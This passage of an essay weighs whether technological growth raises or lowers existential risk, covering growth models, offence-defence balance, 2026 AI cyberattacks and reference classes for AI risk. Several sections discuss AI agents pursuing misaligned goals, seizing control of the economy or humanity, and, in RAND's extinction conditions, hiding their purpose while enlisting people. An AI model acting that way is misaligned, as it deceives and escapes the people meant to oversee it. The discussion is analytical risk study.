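Charles Jones reaches more cautious conclusions with similar tools. In his 2016 Russian roulette model, a planner with γ above 1 eventually stops inventing, because more wealth adds less and less to an already comfortable life, while each new invention still puts that life at risk. Stopping is safe in Jones's model because existing technology carries no risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that existing technology is risky, which largely explains their different result.

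In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones treats AI as a single gamble that could bring much faster growth or extinction. According to Faster, please!, he finds that people with ordinary attitudes to risk should be very cautious about taking this gamble for economic gains alone. They might accept more risk if AI also helped them live longer, because longer lives directly offset the danger of early death.

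In a 2025 paper, Jones asks how much to spend on reducing the risk. The value people place on their own lives gives a sense of the scale. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that a year of life in the United States was worth about five times annual consumption per person in 2019. By that estimate, a 1% risk of death for someone with 40 years left is as bad as losing 0.01 × 40 × 5 = 2 years' consumption. This figure leaves out the value of future generations. It is also the value of removing the risk completely, so how much to spend depends on how far the money would reduce the risk, which is poorly known.

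Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the largest chance of immediate extinction that a planner would accept in return for faster growth. The alternative is a world without such AI that grows by 1.75% a year. These are their results with a discount rate of 3%:

| γ | Growth of 5% a year with AI | Growth of 30% a year with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% |
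| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% |

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a preference with γ above 1 makes long-term survival possible, but it also makes the planner refuse nearly any gamble on growth. These results are compatible because someone with this preference would welcome growth that shortens an existing danger but reject growth that brings a substantial new one.

Growiec and Prettner also consider a risk that mounts with growth. They imagine that an AI system has taken control of the economy and fixed its goals before anyone, including the system, realised that growth was dangerous. Nobody then spends anything on safety. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, with a constant of proportionality ε, steady growth at rate g makes it climb in a straight line. Extinction is certain in the end, and if consumption starts at subsistence level, the expected time until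 it happens is:

expected survival = √(π / (2 × ε × g))

In Growiec and Prettner's model, if ε is 0.0001 (an invented figure), humanity lasts 560 years on average with growth of 5% a year and 229 years with growth of 30%. Faster growth shortens this time because technology never reaches a safe level. They expect a Kuznets curve instead, with risk rising and then falling, if the AI system could revise its goals as it learned about the danger. Their pessimistic result therefore comes from assuming that nobody can respond, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hopeful one comes from assuming that someone responds well.

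### Does the time of perils end?

A forecaster who expects risk to rise with technological power needs a special reason to think it will later fall. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, points out that if today's risk is high because technology is powerful, the far more powerful technology of the future should make it higher still. The length of the dangerous period also matters, because at a risk of 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten. Thorstad calculates, both in this paper and in a later version, *High risk, low reward*, that if the risk stayed at 20% a century forever, the future would be worth only about four more centuries.

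Thorstad considers several reasons why the danger might pass. He thinks the hope that humanity will grow wiser is too vague to justify expecting a large fall in risk. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but natural hazards make up only a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total risk. Thorstad thinks the argument from the Kuznets curve is probably the best available, but he has two main doubts about it.

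The first objection is that Aschenbrenner's original model made consumption the source of danger. Burning more fuel does worsen climate change, but the risks from engineered diseases and AI come from knowledge, which people may keep accumulating even if they consume less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their new model is robust to this criticism because technology raises the hazard directly. That answers the objection as he put it, but giving up consumption still reduces every risk in their model, and it offsets the hazard from new technology only if β is greater than α. Suppose that α is 2 and β is 1.5. If technology doubles and society puts the whole gain into safety, the hazard still rises by 41%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger because catastrophe would otherwise be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. That is a good reason to study the hopeful case,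 but not evidence for it. Aschenbrenner conceded in the abstract of his 2020 version that, under some conditions, "it may be impossible to avert an eventual existential catastrophe".

Spending on safety may also fail to reduce risk when the protective technology is itself dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of equipment for deflecting asteroids, which could also steer one towards the earth. Ord thinks developing it might do more harm than good.

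Thorstad's second doubt is that no planner chooses how much the whole world spends on safety. A country that reduces existential risk pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each government would rather leave the work to others. The simulation gives a rough estimate of the effect. If every government acts as if it governed 5% of the world's people and counts only the benefit to its own citizens, each values a given reduction in risk at a twentieth of its worth to the world. Serious spending on safety then starts about a century later, when the hazard rate is seven to nine times as high as the original peak, and the chance of lasting survival falls from 65% to a few per cent.

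In a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, someone who appears to be the researcher Carl Shulman goes further, arguing that states develop dangerous technologies because they fear their rivals, not because they are too poor to forgo them. A new car matters less to people as they get richer, but wealth doesn't obviously make a government less afraid of losing a war. The United States, the richest country in the world, built one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. The large reduction in warheads since the 1980s shows that rivals can sometimes agree to disarm, but it followed an easing of their rivalry, so it is weak evidence that growing wealth leads to disarmament.

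Ben Snodin led a review of Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, in consultation with Trammell, who had supervised it. In *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, Snodin and his colleagues found some common objections weak but a few less common ones strong. In their follow-up, *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, they ask whether it makes sense to treat nuclear weapons as a consumption good, which is close to the point about rivals. They also ask what would happen if risk depended on the rate of technological change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since addressed the second question with their model of transition risk, but that model still has a single planner.

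Faster growth can reduce risk even when policy is bad. If all risk is state risk and governments spend too little on safety at every level of technology, passing through those levels faster reduces exposure. Faster growth becomes harmful when policy improves at a pace that doesn't depend on technology and technology gets ahead of it, as in the counterexample. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer. They think the harm from such a failure would have to outweigh a potentially large benefit from growth, but nobody has measured either.

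### Using a delay for safety research

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) applies the same distinction between state and transition risk to AI alone. Its model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that dominates the best human experts at nearly all mental tasks. Gan takes his main figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of an irreversible loss of human control, which is a cumulative risk of 1.386. Gan assumes that half of this is state risk and half is transition risk, and that the danger ends if people are still in control at the end of the period.

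Safety research done during a slowdown reduces the danger from every later model. If people learned nothing in the meantime, slowing down would only add state risk. In Gan's example, a 12-month pause at the start adds just 0.018 to cumulative risk, because the first models are not very dangerous. The year's research cuts the later risk from 1.386 to 0.493, bringing the total to 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% probability of catastrophe.

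Because Gan set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would produce that 40%, the example can't show how well a real pause would work. But if people learned nothing during the year of waiting, it would add 0.028 to cumulative risk, so the research would have to remove just 2% of the later danger to offset this. This conclusion relies on Gan's assumption that the hazard rises very steeply, with three-quarters of the danger in the last three months. A pause near the end would be much riskier, because keeping the strongest model running would then carry a hazard of about 0.6 a month, or a 45% chance of catastrophe in a single month.

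## Do defences keep pace with new means of destruction?

A pause for safety research helps only if the research produces protection that works and people put it to use. The danger from any new weapon depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how hard it is to do harm with a given level of technology compared with preventing that harm. A trend in destructive power covers only one side of this balance. In the simplest case:

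expected successful attacks = number of attempts × share that get past the defences

Suppose 100 groups each attempt one attack a year and defences stop 99% of the attacks. On average, one attack a year succeeds. If cheaper weapons raise the number of attempts to 1,000 but better defences stop 99.9%, the average is still one. The falling battlefield casualty rates that Dupuy found are a real example of defences keeping pace with weapons.

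An average is less reassuring when a single successful attack would do irreversible harm. If defences stop 99% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the defences would have to stop 99.99%. Protection that works well against ordinary crime can therefore be far too weak against an existential threat.

### When both sides invest more

Strategists often express the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack to overcome one dollar of defence. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. This matters for AI because it could multiply the efforts of attackers and defenders at the same time.

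One of their models concerns software with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each searching independently, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these averages:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
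|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort by both sides helps the attacker. Once the defender has found more than half of the flaws, extra effort by both sides leaves the attacker with fewer to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe get the same pattern for invasions by land. A large enough defending army can cover a whole border, but a small one leaves gaps where the attacker can concentrate, as Germany did in 1940 by going around the fortifications of France's Maginot Line.

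The pattern depends on two conditions. A full defence at any one point must be able to stop an attack there, and the defender must be able to cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors packed closely enough to block every path would interfere with one another. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target. If 10 missiles meet 10 interceptors, one gets through on average, but if 1,000 meet 1,000, 100 do. Growth on both sides then keeps favouring the attacker, however large their forces become, which makes it hard to shield cities from a large nuclear arsenal.

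The software model's result also depends heavily on its assumption about repairs. If the defender repairs only half the flaws it finds, the attacker can use 1.8 flaws when each side finds two and 5 when each side finds all ten, so better tools help the attacker throughout this range. The result could also shift in the defender's favour, since automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens for later work, so their analysis does not cover engineered pandemics, which Ord ranks as the greatest danger after AI.

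### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom is less hopeful that protection will always be possible. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. The balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet because of luck more than wise policy.

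His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The method would be a recipe for ruin in Nielsen's sense. Keeping it secret would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery. Governments could not remove such common materials from circulation, and even a very small share of people willing to destroy a city would be enough to destroy hundreds of cities. Real bombs require material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew this before doing the physics.

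The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's people as devastation, so the hypothesis could be true without any existential catastrophe. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

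He distinguishes four ways in which a world can be vulnerable:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use their most destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Many people gain from acts that are slightly harmful but devastating in total | Global warming several times worse than it is |
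| 0 | People use a technology in good faith without knowing its danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

The types call for different kinds of protection. The best protection against a first strike may be a secure means of retaliation. Both superpowers had one by the mid-1960s, partly because submarines were so hard to find, and strategists widely believe this made war less likely. But the threat of retaliation would not deter someone who wanted everyone to die.

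Reducing the number of people who want to misuse a new weapon would help surprisingly little. Suppose the weapon leads to devastation if enough people want to misuse it, but nobody knows how many is enough. Halving their number prevents disaster only if the threshold lies between the old number and the new one. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering a factor of 1,000, halving lowers the risk by ten percentage points, or by five if the scale covers a factor of a million. Bostrom suggests a reduction of 5% or 10% for this reason, and the same reasoning applies to a defence that stops half of all attempts.

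He concludes that a general solution would require extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance. For type 1, he describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, which he regards as well known. One is that a government with such a system might become impossible to remove, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that worldwide state surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient to deal with easy mass destruction.

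### Have countermeasures always arrived?

The record so far gives some reason to doubt that attackers will gain a large advantage over defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues that people have often expected new technologies to upset the balance and have usually been wrong. Advances in computing and biology over the past century gave attackers far greater powers, but they strengthened defenders too. He expects AI to follow the same pattern, and cites a long-run graph of deaths in conflict that shows no clear trend.

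O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance between offence and defence. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defenders, and the armies killed one another in enormous numbers partly because neither could break through. When attackers have an overwhelming advantage, the other side may surrender quickly, and few people die. The balance could therefore change greatly while the death rate stays flat.

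Another reply is that damaging attacks give people reasons to pay for protection. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* compares fears that this balance will be badly upset with predictions that civilisation would collapse as oil ran short. High oil prices gave people reasons to find more oil and use less of it. The argument is plausible for burglary or computer fraud, where the victims survive and learn. But the incentive is strongest after the damage, and after an existential catastrophe there would be no chance to apply the lesson.

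### Four responses from the twentieth century

How much comfort history offers therefore depends on whether people responded before or after great harm, and on how long they took.

| Danger | Response | Timing | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Vaccination and worldwide eradication | After enormous harm | 181 years from the first vaccine to the last natural case |
| Air crashes | Investigation and stricter safety rules | After harm, crash by crash | About 50 years for a tenfold fall in the rate of fatal accidents |
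| Loss of the ozone layer | A treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible | Before most of the harm | 13 years from the first warning to the treaty |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Treaty and inspections | After the destruction of two cities, before any wider nuclear war | 23 years from the first bomb to the treaty |

Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the disease still killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization intensified its eradication campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. The delay in eradicating smallpox had more to do with manufacture, transport and organisation than with discovery. Vaccines now arrive much faster. In 2020 the first Covid-19 vaccines to pass large trials won approval within a year of the virus's identification, but the official death toll had already reached about 1.5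 million.

Flying became safer as people learned from repeated crashes. Investigators study each crash, and regulators and manufacturers change designs, training and procedures to make similar crashes less likely. The rate of fatal accidents on commercial flights fell more than tenfold between 1970 and the late 2010s. This method works because each crash kills a limited number of people and leaves evidence. Airlines also have a strong interest in safety, since frightened passengers stop buying tickets.

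The ozone treaty is the best precedent for acting in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Agreement was easier because only a few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, and the damage could be measured and reversed. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from nearly every part of the economy, and emissions are higher today than when governments signed the first climate treaty in 1992.

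Efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons have done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and even now only nine do. This is partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and partly because the material for a bomb is hard to make. The treaty did not stop the two superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

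We can't estimate a success rate from these four cases, because they are famous for having gone fairly well. But they show that a good response can take decades even when people understand the danger. If technology advanced ten times as fast and diplomacy did not speed up, the 13 years between the ozone warning and the treaty would contain 130 years of technological progress at the previous pace.

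### Building protection first

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything that is possible, because the order still matters. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives in ten years and a complete defence against it in thirty, and that the hazard rate in between is 0.5% a year. The probability of catastrophe during the twenty-year gap is 9.5%. Bringing the defence forward by ten years or delaying the danger by ten years cuts this to 4.9%, and doing both cuts it to zero because the two technologies then arrive together.

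Bostrom would apply the principle, for example, by speeding up ways to monitor disease outbreaks and detect secret weapons programmes, and by discouraging research that makes bomb material cheaper to produce. He also says the approach offers no solution where protection stays much harder than destruction even after both technologies have matured.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related programme in 2023 called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over others, such as cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and more secure software. This is partly an answer to the centralised control that Bostrom considers, because ordinary people and small communities that can protect themselves have less need of a powerful authority to watch everyone. But the programme addresses some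 of Bostrom's vulnerabilities better than others, since clean air and secure software would not stop a state from launching a nuclear first strike.

Nielsen asks how a civilisation can supply enough safety to keep up with what science makes possible. Markets can provide a great deal of aviation safety, because an airline that prevents crashes keeps its customers. But they can still provide far too little protection against global disasters, because a laboratory that prevents a pandemic protects billions of people who will never pay it. Thorstad fears that governments will also provide far too little.

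The main objection to developing protective technologies first, which goes back to von Neumann, is that they often come from the same knowledge as destructive ones. Nielsen gives the current example of brain-computer implants, which some people hope would help humanity resist a hostile superintelligence but which might also create new opportunities for abuse. The objection has less force against air filters, which are of little use as weapons, than against research on how diseases spread. Differential development is therefore easier when the protection is a specific product than when it is a general ability.

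### Cybersecurity in 2026

Finding flaws in software is an extreme case of shared knowledge, because attackers and defenders look for the same thing. The only way to favour defenders is to let them look first. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release and gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. It was unclear how useful this head start was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but could not establish how much better it was at finding them in practice.

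Restricting one company's model also gave defenders a head start of only months. By early December, British government testers had found two newer OpenAI models far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding ways into a network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Both broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, which an earlier OpenAI model had never managed. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the results do not show that the models could avoid detection by a capable security team.

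Attackers were meanwhile using cheaper tools. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers had combined inexpensive AI models with software that security professionals designed to test their own defences. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they relied on familiar weaknesses. The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

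The NCSC's annual figures show no steady rise before then. The agency counted 89 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, according to Quinn's *UK Facing 4 Major Cyber-Attacks Each Week, Warns NCSC*. It counted 80 in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. If the agency used the same definition throughout, serious incidents fell by more than half in the last of those years, while AI progressed rapidly. The jump began only after that count ended, and a few months is too short a period to establish a new trend.

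The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency thinks automated defences will eventually be the best answer to automated attacks. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, in which attackers gain first and defenders gain later, but the cause is different. In their model, attackers benefit at first because defenders have not found the flaws. In Britain in 2026, attackers mostly benefited because organisations had not fixed problems that security experts already understood. That is closer to the version of the model in which defenders fix only half the flaws they find and better tools keep helping attackers.

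Repairs are slow for reasons that better AI does not automatically remove. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Chismon quotes a maxim that attack problems are technical and defence problems are political. An attacker needs only a method that works, while a defender may have to persuade managers to replace old equipment or interrupt a service that customers depend on. Help Net Security cites security researcher Florian Roth's observation that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to shut down an important system still takes an hour. Money is part of the problem too. Attacks cost British organisations almost $20 billion a year, according to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, and the head of the NCSC complains that many leaders have got away with buying technology "on the cheap".

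The evidence from 2026 supports a modest version of Tabarrok's view. Effective protection existed and attackers had not overwhelmed it, but many organisations left it unused, as many countries had done with the smallpox vaccine. Software is also unusually favourable to defenders. A company can send a repair to millions of machines within a day, and victims can restore damaged systems from backups. Nobody can do either for people infected with an engineered disease, so protection against such a disease would have to be in place before the first attack.

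## Is AI the kind of technology these trends describe?

The history of growth, weapons and defences is a guide to AI only if AI resembles the inventions that made that history. To estimate a probability from the past, a forecaster needs a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. But every case belongs to many such sets. An insurer estimating the chance that a driver will crash could look at drivers in the same city, of the same age or with the same model of car, and would find a different accident rate in each group. Statisticians have no general rule for choosing between reference classes, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

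According to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the choice might change the estimate by about 20% in car insurance but can change it more than a thousandfold for AI.

### How the answer moves with the class

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected historical frequencies that might serve as a starting point for AI. Depending on how he combined them, the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 came out anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to one in six. These are his figures for a fifty-year period:

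| Reference class | Average estimate of extinction | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |
| AI systems so far, judged by their worst incidents | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Inventions that once seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

No invention has caused human extinction, so the 3.9% comes from a formula much like Laplace's rule. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, Freitas-Groff's starting assumption gives

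chance of extinction from the next invention = 0.5 / (n + 1)

The result depends on how finely one counts. Counting seven broad categories of invention gives 6.3% and counting 80 separate inventions gives 0.6%, which are almost exactly the ends of his range. Counting a thousand major inventions, including anaesthetics and the bicycle, would give 0.05%. The historical record contains no extinctions however one counts, so the estimate falls only because the list gets longer, and most of the added inventions have little in common with AI.

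Weapons of mass destruction are a much smaller class, with three members (nuclear, chemical and biological weapons). For this class the formula gives 12.5%, nearly all of it from the starting assumption. The history of these weapons is more informative. Governments controlled them closely, mostly refrained from using them and signed treaties to limit them. AI fits this class poorly because companies build it to sell, and it requires no material as scarce as enriched uranium. The comparison probably exaggerates both how destructive AI is and how easily governments could restrict it.

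AI has so many uses that it fits more naturally among general-purpose technologies such as electricity. These technologies changed the whole economy over decades and caused many accidents, but none of them directly threatened extinction. However, enriching uranium for the first atomic bombs took enormous amounts of electricity, so whether electricity counts as safe depends on whether one includes its indirect effects. There have also been few general-purpose technologies, and none of the earlier ones could do the work of an inventor.

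The most alarming class is the arrival of a more capable species. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans reached them. Freitas-Groff points out that humans are one of eight living species of great ape and that, as far as he knows, the other seven have driven no species to extinction. The figure falls from 50% to 6% when averaged over all eight, and to 0.1% when averaged over some 450 species of primate. So the estimate varies by a factor of 450 within this class, depending on whether AI would be like humans or like primates in general.

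Intelligence may not be what made humans dominant. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, note that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Human power may come mostly from culture and accumulated knowledge, which AI systems already share with us. We also have a say in how AI systems are designed, an advantage that mammoths lacked with humans.

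Critics call such disputes "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering with its own favourite comparison. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which one a high estimate depends on. In his figures, a probability far above 5% depends mainly on the analogy with humans and other animals. He also estimates that AI would come to control 16% to 26% of humanity's resources on average, so these precedents are better evidence for a large shift of power than for extinction.

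Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of the classes bears on the two main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. I find that hard to dispute as a criticism of the numbers. The comparisons can still show what someone believes about AI, because people choose the class that matches the features they think matter most.

### AI as normal technology

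Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the fullest case for grouping AI with electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the world as other powerful technologies did, through people and institutions that adopt it at their own pace, and that governments should treat it accordingly.

Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide this process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and organisations and laws finally adapt. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until they redesigned their factories, which took decades. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay.

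If this is right, it weakens the third premise of the argument from trends, that AI will increase human power faster than earlier technologies did. A capability that nobody uses adds little to what people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) supports the claim by reporting that, almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. But it also reports that use rose dramatically once ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. A single design change removed that barrier, so not every limit on the speed of adoption lasts for decades.

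Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of making AI's goals compatible with what people want. Many researchers think powerful AI will be safe only if it is aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely on familiar measures such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes, and they don't expect this to be especially hard or to need a scientific breakthrough. They see many opportunities to step in because they think risks arise when people deploy AI, not while developing it.

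Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, replied that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* hardly discussed AI that improves itself. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better technical design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the system. In a footnote, however, they concede that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere near achieving this. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed makes that judgement less certain, though such a speedup is not yet self-sustaining improvement.

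Another reply, from the essay *AI is not normal technology*, is that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but it doesn't follow that AI belongs with past technologies. This seems correct, because a slow start is evidence about how fast AI's effects arrive, not about what kind of thing AI is. A new species could also spread slowly before it took over.

The journalist Derek Thompson raised the objection that matters most for catastrophic risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson 2026), he asked whether AI is a normal technology. He accepted the argument that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he was not reassured about its dangers, because AI develops abilities that even its makers did not foresee. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their argument about slow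 adoption was never meant to cover misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or wait for a regulator. The risk of misuse depends instead on the offence–defence balance.

Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly optimistic about the balance between attackers and defenders. Automated tools that find software flaws far faster than an unaided person have been freely available for years, and defenders now use them routinely. The transition was rough, and for a while teenagers could bring down some of the world's largest websites. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help hospitals and power companies defend themselves and to improve checks on orders for synthetic DNA. They think restricting the most capable models would gain only a few months before others caught up.

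Slow adoption therefore offers little protection against deliberate harm. Someone could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about the economy and still expect AI to make small groups much more dangerous.

### Machines that act by themselves

The opposite view is that AI will be more dangerous than the trend suggests because it can act by itself. Some older inventions could also do harm without anyone directing them. A landmine explodes without an order, and a computer worm spreads from machine to machine. But a landmine can't adapt when someone walks around it, whereas an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, can choose new methods and set itself intermediate goals.

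Autonomy makes it less reliable to extrapolate from past trends to AI, in both directions. Humanity survived the nuclear age partly because people repeatedly decided not to fire, but their restraint is poor evidence about a system that makes its own decisions. The record of human malice is also poor evidence, since an AI system need not share Aum Shinrikyo's goals. To show that autonomy also makes the risk higher, one has to argue that such systems would have harmful goals and enough ability to achieve them.

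The first of the ten arguments Grace and Young list is that people will build capable agents, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to them. One of their counterarguments is that corporations also pursue goals of their own and can do things no individual can, yet we don't usually regard them as an existential risk. But corporations consist of people, who can report what they see or refuse to cooperate, and an AI system may have no such members.

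Another argument in the list is much closer to the argument from trends. Its two steps are that AI will have very large effects and that large effects generally raise the chance of large risks. Grace and Young object that continuing to produce the world's electricity also has enormous effects, compared with stopping, and nobody counts power stations as an existential risk for that reason. Another worry is that AI will empower people whose ideas of a good future are terrible for everyone else, and they similarly object that this applies to anything that empowers people.

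AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* also raises this problem for the argument from speed. If rapid change is dangerous because people have too little time to respond, there is reason to worry about many technologies, and it is unclear whether this reasoning picks out the dangerous ones. Suppose that an argument would have applied to 50 past technologies and that one of them really did endanger humanity. The fact that the argument applies to a new technology then implies a 2% chance that the technology is dangerous. That is enough to justify a closer look, but not to conclude that the risk is very high.

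A stronger version of the argument from trends would need some feature that separates AI from electricity, and the obvious candidate is the ability to act alone. But adding that feature would make the argument depend on disputed claims about what AI systems will want. The original argument was attractive partly because it avoided those claims.

### Checking the routes to extinction

Another approach is to ask how AI could cause a catastrophe and what would have to go wrong. For asteroids, scientists can combine this approach with the historical record. They have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any they have seen. No comparable theory exists for AI, but people can still examine specific ways it could cause a catastrophe.

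A team at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because they thought humans were too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove this by looking at nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

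| Route | Finding |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Some people would most likely survive, even if every existing warhead exploded |
| Engineered disease | A plausible extinction threat, though isolated communities would be very hard to reach |
| Ordinary climate change | Not an extinction threat, since people could move towards the poles |
| Deliberate release of much stronger greenhouse gases | Could make the whole planet uninhabitable |

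Extinction is very difficult to cause. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. None of the scenarios could happen by accident. The team concluded that an AI system could succeed only if it had extinction as an objective, controlled the necessary physical systems, got people to help while hiding its purpose, and kept going after the society that maintained it had collapsed. But they thought somebody might build a system that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

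A list of requirements can make a disaster look less likely than it is. If each of the four had an independent 30% chance of being met, the chance of all four would be 0.8%. But meeting one may well make the others more likely, because the same general ability that lets a system deceive people could help it gain control of equipment. If meeting one requirement raised the chance of each of the others to 70%, the chance of all four would be about 10%. These percentages are invented, and RAND gave none. Researchers can therefore learn what to watch for by studying mechanisms and still not know how worried to be.

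RAND also set a very high bar, human extinction. An AI system that took permanent control of humanity without killing everyone would cause an existential catastrophe but not meet that bar, and the same might be true of a disaster from which the survivors never recovered. The team could also examine only routes that people have already thought of, whereas a trend in total risk would include unknown routes, if anyone could measure it. RAND's method has the advantage of leading to specific precautions. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, all of which would help whether the threat came from AI or from people.

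### The break-in at Hugging Face

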